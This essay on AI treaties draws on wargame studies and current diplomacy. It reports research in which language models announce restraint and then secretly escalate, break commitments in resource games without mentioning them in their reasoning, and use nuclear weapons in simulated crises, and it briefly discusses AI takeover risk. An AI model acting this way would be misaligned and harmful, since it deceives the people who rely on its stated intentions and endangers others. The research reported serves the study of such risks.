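Snow Globe, a system from the research arm of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, uses models for open-ended games. One model acts as moderator, and others play people with written personalities. Every player states a plan in ordinary language, and the moderator combines the plans into a story of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, tested it on a dispute between two invented countries and ran each version 20 times:

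| Leaders | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The personalities clearly affected the results here, unlike in the comparison with the experts. But the doves were instructed to avoid war at all costs, and the hawks to put national goals first even if that required starting a war. The models mostly followed these instructions, which is not the same as simulating how a cautious or an aggressive politician thinks. Hogan and Brennen themselves warn against taking the raw probabilities seriously.

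The choice of model can also affect the result. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when this didn't fit the personality it was playing. A researcher who used it for an AI treaty game might see many agreements and wrongly attribute them to the treaty's terms. In April 2025, Brennan and colleagues, who include CIA staff, used Snow Globe to have six people play a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. Three quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. An assistant like this doesn't have to behave like a human to help think of possible treaty clauses.

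### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known games between models are in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

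This set-up resembles a treaty where compliance is secret, because a model could announce restraint and then do something else. The models' actions matched their announcements between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the model. Claude's matched in 84% of cases when the stakes were low, but as the crisis approached nuclear use, it usually went further than it had announced. If human governments behaved like this, a long record of compliance with a modest treaty would be poor evidence that they would comply when the stakes were high.

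GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack in the 19th, just before time ran out. This resembles the last-turn attacks in Intelligence Rising. However, the percentages come from about six plays without a deadline and eight with one, and the scenarios also differed, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

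*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games played by AI models. None of the models chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when they were losing. Only 9% of the human teams studied by Schneider and colleagues used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis. The models played a different scenario and had many more turns to use the weapons, but the gap is too large to treat the models as substitutes for people.

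Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because their training texts contain a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. League and Dawson point instead to the instructions the models are given. In their game, models ran two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

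League and Dawson don't claim to have found what caused their models' restraint. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their models initially had no set goals and could write any move they liked. Either difference might explain the restraint. A researcher could separate their effects by running games with and without a set goal, and with and without a menu of moves. With models as players, 100 games of each of the four combinations would be affordable.

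Their result also matters for games with human players. Intelligence Rising gives every team victory conditions, which may lead players to break treaties they would otherwise have kept. Nobody has published a comparison of the game with and without those conditions.

### Do models keep their promises?

Several studies from 2026 let models make promises about shared resources, but none concerns a treaty on AI. The closest test on AI itself, the race by Pham and colleagues, has no agreement to break.

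*When Agents Lie* measured how often models broke commitments in ten-round games. In a "tragedy of the commons", players share a resource that overuse destroys. In a "public goods" game, they decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. *When Agents Lie* (2026) gives these rates of broken commitments:

| Model family | Commons, average | Public goods, average | Public goods, first round | Public goods, last round |
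|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 26% | 97% | 5% |
| Claude | 54% | 20% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama | 10% | 88% | 89% | 90% |

Llama was the most reliable partner in one game and the least reliable in the other, so a researcher who used only one game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model can be trusted. The fall in GPT's and Claude's rates is also contrary to the pattern in AI wargames, where players tend to defect late.

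Models often break promises without any sign that they considered them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined 8,815 cases in which a model announced one action and took another. In 4,724 of them, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the promise. In one fishing game, GPT-5-nano announced a catch of one fish but took five, the most the rules allowed one player, after reasoning that the stock would survive because the others were taking none. Human players who cheat in Intelligence Rising usually know they are cheating and worry about getting caught, so inspections can deter them. Inspections might do less to deter a model that has lost track of its promise.

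Other results suggest that models differ widely. In a contribution game without communication or a manager, described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude cooperated every time, DeepSeek 64% of the time and Qwen never. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the prisoner's dilemma. People typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, but every model either cooperated well above this range or never cooperated. People also tend to contribute less to a public good as a game goes on. Only one of the twelve models showed this decline, whereas a simple formula from 2001, in which players contribute more when others do, reproduced it well.

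A treaty simulation with such models could produce almost any breach rate, depending on which model the researcher chose. Running 10,000 games with one model makes the estimate of that model's breach rate very precise, but no closer to the rate for human governments.

Models may be more useful for finding out how an agreement fails once a certain kind of party has joined it. *Social Priors* (2026) placed one model trained to be antisocial in a shared fishery with four ordinary models that could sustain the fish without it. In one run, the antisocial model caught 30 tons in the first month while each of the others caught 10. No group with such a member kept its fishery going for the full twelve months. The result fits the outsider problem in the Singapore game, where companies that nobody was playing continued their research.

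Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because such games provide data on models, not on human judgment. This is right as long as people make the decisions. If governments come to rely on AI advisers, as all the important actors did in Optimal China, the advisers' habits will influence the negotiations. League and Dawson want AI systems in wargames for this reason, but only after researchers have calibrated both the systems and the games.

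### What a wargame can establish

Defenders of wargames don't usually claim that the games predict anything. Panda and Reddie think a game that people play once or twice is valuable mainly for showing how and why the players reach their decisions, which is why the discussion afterwards matters so much. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers or a treaty on superintelligence, but a game about either can at least show what people think of doing and what they overlook.

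This defence applies to claims that something can happen. A single game is enough to show that a hurried negotiator may sign a treaty without noticing a missing clause, or that a government may promise restraint on behalf of a company it doesn't control. The defence also applies to the options players come up with. A real government that is behind could consider China's offer in the Singapore game, even if players rarely make such offers.

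Some events in a game may happen only because of its rules. Stealing a model would undermine a cap on training in the real world just as it does in a game, but players may start a war on the last turn because they know they won't have to live with the consequences. The claim that the side that is behind may attack therefore needs support from outside the games, and the commitment problem provides some.

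Players' reports of what they lacked are also fairly strong evidence when several groups independently name the same thing. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, all four groups wanted China's cooperation, and players felt the lack of a private channel to Beijing. Current and former officials are well placed to judge what their own government lacks, but they can't say whether Beijing would use such a channel.

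Explanations of why agreements form or fail are weaker. The idea that late negotiations run out of time deserves some confidence. It appears in Intelligence Rising, fits the advice of players in RAND's exercises, and follows from simple models in which the temptation to cheat grows as the technology gets closer. Payne's deadline games also support it, though only for AI models. The idea that early trust leads to treaties comes mainly from the facilitators' impressions, and some groups might have both trusted each other and signed treaties because they were friendly to begin with.

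The games can't be used to estimate how often real governments would sign or break an AI treaty. The finding that at least one team usually defects comes from a handful of treaties under one set of rules. The games also can't establish how much inspections help, because players hardly ever set them up. Nor can they be used to predict how a Republican president or the Chinese leadership would behave.

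Wargames are also unreliable for showing that an agreement is safe. Suppose a flaw would ruin a treaty in one game in 20. There would be a 77% chance of not seeing it in five treaty games, and an 11% chance of not seeing it in 43. A draft treaty that survives a few wargames may still have such a flaw, so to find it, organisers should recruit players who are good at cheating and ask them to break the treaty.

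## Real AI arrangements set against these conditions

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI model a state or company may build. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI risks. UN negotiators are about to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, and the leading AI companies have made safety pledges that they enforce themselves. These arrangements are far more modest than the treaties in Intelligence Rising, but the games suggest checking them for alarm on both sides, enough time, leverage, verification, security for the side that is behind, and a good chance of surviving a change of government.

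### What Trump and Xi agreed

The AI contacts grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), American officials proposed a way to report AI-related national security incidents at a meeting in New York that month between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

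President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the visit produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two results but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

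The summit produced no limits on training, chips or deployment, and no inspections. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

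The channel resembles what players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished they had, a private line to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. Even an incident channel needs some verification, because its value depends on whether the other side believes the message. Suppose an AI on American computers attacks Chinese networks, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington ordered the attack and that the AI acted alone. If the AI acted alone, Washington would certainly report it. If Washington would send the same report 80% of the time when it had ordered the attack, the report should raise Beijing's belief that the AI acted alone only from 50% to 56%. If each alert had to include technical evidence that a guilty government could fake only 20% of the time, that belief should rise to 83% instead.

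Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced a broader agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

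The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no commitment on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In the Singapore game, the two sides hurried to sign a text that one of them had misread. Governments that publish separate accounts have even more room to disagree later about what they promised.

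### Little alarm, and pressure without an offer

The bargaining model from Plan A and Optimal China helps explain why the two governments could agree on a channel but not on a limit. If the United States again has a 90% chance of winning a race, and Washington puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% and Beijing at 5%, removing the whole risk would be worth 1.4 to the two countries together. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. A pause whose drawbacks came to 5 would therefore leave the two countries worse off. A channel that removed a twentieth of the risk would be worth 0.045 to the United States and 0.025 to China, so both would want it if its drawbacks came to 0.01 for each. Governments that are only slightly worried can therefore agree on measures with small drawbacks, but this is little evidence of whether they would accept measures with large ones.

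The United States has leverage through chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Salib would use such pressure to get a mutual deal, but that works only if China knows how it could end the pressure. Bessent treated the two matters as separate, telling CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it can buy under licence while it tries to build its own, which suggests this leverage may shrink.

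China got little reassurance about what the United States would do with a decisive lead in AI. The closest things to it from the Shenzhen meeting were an agreement to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" and Trump's statement, as reported by Xinhua, that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. Neither is an autonomy guarantee, because neither covers what happens if one country builds a far more powerful AI than the other.

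Because the AI dialogue is attached to the trade talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt it, as a naval clash interrupted the talks in the Singapore game. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts about whether the détente can withstand the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the tariff truce is also on the agenda. The link could also help, because negotiators who discuss tariffs and AI together have more to trade.

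There is one encouraging sign that AI commitments can survive a change of government. In November 2024, after Trump had won the election, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump's administration announced a wider version of the same idea. The promise was easy for the new administration to adopt because it required almost no sacrifice, as neither country was known to be planning to let an AI launch its missiles.

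### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva decided to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a further human decision. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts now have two years to produce a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted five years of work towards a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

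Verification will be especially hard. The same drone can wait for a person's order or attack by itself, depending on its software, and its operator can change the software in minutes. An inspector who examined it in a hangar would learn little about how it would behave in a war. AI training at least requires many traceable chips, but a weapon that runs a finished model needs very few. Any rule will probably depend on records that armies keep about their own decisions, and a government could refuse to show these to an enemy.

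The two years end in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election, and a new president takes office two months later, so a government that dislikes the text can wait. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few determined states can block or weaken the result.

Other governments could then write a treaty without the objectors. They did so with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and most of the world's countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. That treaty still saved lives because many of the countries that joined had been using landmines. If the same three powers refused to sign a ban on autonomous weapons, the outsider problem would be much larger, because their armies are the most likely to build the most advanced of these weapons.

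### Company pledges and the law against cartels

The companies' best-known joint text is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each company promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each chooses its own thresholds and judges its own compliance, as if a treaty in a wargame left each team to inspect itself.

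Some pledges also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects a careful company from the sucker's payoff, where it restrains itself and a rival doesn't, but it also lets one reckless company free the others from their promises. If five companies made such a pledge, and each had an independent 10% chance per year of releasing an unsafe system, the chance of at least one such release in the first year would be 41%. Axios has reported that leading companies have already weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

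Alarm is more common inside the companies than these pledges suggest. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. No company team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising held back a finished system, so a real company that did so for long would differ from the games in an important way. But a model that stays inside a company can still help build the next one, so holding back a release does not stop the race.

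Companies that are afraid to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law is an obstacle because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

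Public statements alone are weak evidence of such an agreement. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to support a lawsuit without something that points to an actual agreement. A real pact would face much greater legal risk. In a 1978 case, an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

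A pact between the companies is more likely to hold if they set a common limit, watch each other and punish cheating, but these are also features of a cartel. Economists use the compliance condition from the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study price-fixing. A vague public statement is legally safer but does almost nothing to reassure a rival.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the problem for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking the law. Similar guidance could cover test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, but probably not a joint limit on speed. A later government could also withdraw the guidance. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew guidelines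 on cooperation between competitors that had been in place since 2000.

American law allows competitors to lobby together for regulation. If the government then imposed a limit, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, and the limit would also bind companies that had refused to take part. The government would still have to want such a law, and the law would not bind companies in China.

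A joint slowdown could also look unfair to a company that is behind, because it would protect the leaders' market position. The leaders would have to offer that company something, such as access to safety research or a share of computing power, and regulators would have reason to examine those terms closely.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further than anything governments are discussing. It would last until developers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that other powerful states could join. The draft divides training runs into three classes by the number of computing operations they use:

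- **Below 10²²:** no approval or monitoring
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** approval, monitoring and approved training methods only
- **Above 10²⁴:** prohibited

By 2025, developers had already trained several models with more computation than the upper limit allows. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another on that scale.

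Governments would find existing chips and move any group equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, into monitored buildings. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. The United States and China could each check the other independently, so neither would have to trust an international body.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think the treaty would fail without them. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train at the start will take only 10²² after about four years,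 and a developer could then train it without asking anyone.

The response to violations begins with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and could extend to disrupting a dangerous project. Much of this is aimed at outsiders, who could catch up during a pause. By the draft's estimate, a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before another developer did. But if one of the two leading members violated the agreement, no stronger power could punish it. The other could only apply pressure, resume the race or attempt sabotage, the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction.

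Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could break down if a member ran a secret project or a country outside it got ahead. A single discovery might also undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of about 7, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Leaders who suspected a secret project might then decide that abandoning the treaty was safer than staying in it. Because the draft also leaves the chips in existence so that people can keep using AI, a country that openly left could restart quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay a restart by a decade or more, but at a much higher economic cost.

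Another weakness is that the draft mainly controls training. If a finished model could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people used it, which would be more intrusive. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed now might need such controls from the start.

For China, which is behind, the draft improves on a simple freeze in one way, because China would share control of the Executive Council. But the American companies would keep any better models they had trained before the treaty. The United States would give up its lead. To accept the draft, each government would have to fear superintelligence more than it disliked these terms, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither did.

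### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project offers a different design in *AI 2040: Plan A* (the written proposal, not the game of the same name). In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a treaty, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Plan A allows computing power to keep growing, but it regulates the giant computing clusters and tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so that most of the remaining progress comes from more chips. This makes progress more visible, since a new data centre is much easier to see than a new idea. Plan A would also require research ideas to be public, so that other governments and outside scientists could judge whether a system was safe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would suppress dangerous ideas.

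One online commenter reads the plan as assuming that the treaty will eventually collapse and the arms race will resume. If that is right, the main penalty for breaking the treaty is the return of the race, as under grim trigger, and the plan succeeds if safety research has advanced far enough by then. Such a treaty can be worth signing even if everyone expects it to fail eventually.

Critics in the same discussion doubt that slowing algorithmic progress will work while researchers can still talk freely. One fears that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. This critic would restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances and station Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but is open to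 stricter rules with enough political support.

Another participant raised a problem with the critic's proposal. If officials of both governments learned of such a method in each other's labs, either government could use it to run many superintelligent systems, and the other might never know. The agreement would then hold only if each government feared these systems enough not to run them even when it could do so undetected, which takes much more fear than signing a treaty with inspectors does.

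Much of this dispute depends on whether small groups can make large discoveries. One reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If a treaty stopped that 90% and left the rest, the yearly improvement would fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.12, and a hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years instead of four. But this is an average, and one lucky discovery could bring much of that improvement in a single year.

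Letting the number of chips grow makes such a discovery more dangerous. If the stock doubled every year for five years, it would be 32 times its original size. A discovery as important as the transformer would then give a country that broke the treaty about 230 times its original effective computing power, compared with about 7 times if the stock had been frozen. A member of Lightcone, a group that helped produce the scenario, prefers to limit chips and let research continue more slowly, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, and says it might be even better.

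Both designs would have to survive American elections. A treaty that ran from 2030 to the start of 2040 would span two presidential elections. If each election had a 25% chance of ending the treaty, the figure invented earlier, the treaty would have a 56% chance of surviving both. A 28-year treaty, which Scher and colleagues' design might need, would span seven elections and have a 13% chance of surviving them all. The risk per election would have to be below 10% for that treaty to have an even chance.

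### A treaty that lasted and one that ended

Past arms control treaties are one way to check the conditions from the games. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty is still in force. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation.

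| Condition | Partial Test Ban Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared alarm | Strong after the Cuban missile crisis and years of radioactive fallout | Strong in the 1980s, much weaker by the 2010s |
| Time | Almost five years of talks | Six years, with a long interruption |
| Leverage | Each side could go on testing | New American missiles in Europe faced Soviet ones |
| Verification | No inspectors, but others could detect open-air tests from far away | Inspectors until 2001, then mainly satellites and intelligence |
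| Security for the weaker side | Both kept their weapons and could test underground | Both kept their long-range nuclear missiles |
| Change of government | Both leaders were gone within 15 months, and the treaty held | Outlived the Soviet Union, but ended under the sixth American president to deal with it |

At the time of signing, the conditions would have favoured both treaties. The INF Treaty might even have looked the stronger, since it had resident inspectors and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. It lasted 31 years, but a check in 2010 would have been less favourable, because the fear of the 1980s had faded, the inspections had ended, and China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned type. The conditions are therefore more useful for checking a treaty every few years than for predicting at signing whether it will last.

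American intelligence detected the Russian missile, and Washington made the accusation public in 2014, but five years of pressure failed to change Russia's behaviour. Verification therefore didn't decide the outcome, and better inspection would have been of little use without a better response. In the games, a discovered breach usually leads at once to an attack or a race, so they offer little evidence about this slower kind of failure.

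The test ban also suggests a condition missing from the list: cheating should bring little benefit. Since the treaty allowed underground tests, a state gained almost nothing by exploding a bomb in the open air. In the notation of the repeated game, T was barely larger than R. This also explains why the treaty survived even though France and China, which were outside it, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Their tests gave the Soviet Union and the United States little reason to follow.

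Two treaties are weak evidence for these conditions, especially when everyone already knows how they turned out. An analyst who knew only the outcomes could probably find six other conditions that fit them equally well. A better test would have people who don't know the outcomes score many treaties as they stood at signature, then check whether the treaties with higher scores lasted longer.

AI differs from both cases in ways that mostly make an agreement harder. A secret AI project might gain a decisive advantage, whereas a few dozen banned missiles didn't allow Russia to defeat NATO before NATO could respond. Private companies own most advanced AI and sell it to the public, while the missiles belonged to governments. A limit on training becomes weaker as engineers find better methods, which doesn't happen with a limit on the number of missiles. No one has yet found an equivalent of underground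 testing, an alternative that would give states most of what they want from superintelligence without the danger. Existing models and specialised AI for medicine or engineering might come closest, and the draft treaty permits both.

### Hotlines or limits?

Lonergan argues that the channel and dialogue of September 2026 are not arms control and are more usefully judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. Such steps have a good record. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 outlasted the Soviet Union, as did their 1972 agreement on how their warships should behave when they met at sea. The arms control treaty they signed the same year to limit missile defences ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

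Modest measures last partly because they require so little of states. A state gains nothing by secretly breaking a hotline agreement, and it doesn't have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A government that is far behind in AI can accept a hotline without giving up its chance to catch up, and a new president has little reason to cancel one. Officials may also learn from these measures whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, which would save time if an accident later made both governments want a real limit.

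But an existing channel can still fail. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A government may refuse to talk in order to show anger, so a channel can go unused in the kind of crisis it was made for.

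How long an agreement lasts is also a poor measure of its value. Suppose a hotline lowers the yearly risk of an accidental war from 0.1% to 0.05% and lasts 50 years. Over that time it would cut the risk by about 2.5 percentage points. A pause that suspended a 10% yearly risk of an AI disaster would cut the risk by about 27 percentage points in three years. The pause is worth more only if developers use the time to make AI safer, because otherwise the same risk returns when the pause ends.

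The main objection to modest measures is that they don't stop a race. A hotline doesn't reduce the reward for winning, and a government that learns more about its rival's progress may decide to go faster. A measure that makes racing safer could even undermine restraint in some cases. In the earlier example based on RAND's first model, restraint is stable when the shared cost of acceleration is above 18. If that cost were 20 and a hotline reduced it to 17, each country would do better by accelerating. Since the two countries are already racing, this is no reason to refuse a hotline today, but a hotline shouldn't be counted as progress towards a limit.

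Supporters of a limit can still start with small steps. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with confidence-building and transparency, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Washington and Moscow followed a similar sequence in 1963, when they agreed on the hotline less than two months before signing the test ban. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both agreements, so the hotline may not have helped produce the test ban. The test ban also took almost five years of talks. If talks on an AI limit had begun with the September summit and taken as long, they would end in 2031, a year after superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's no-treaty scenario.
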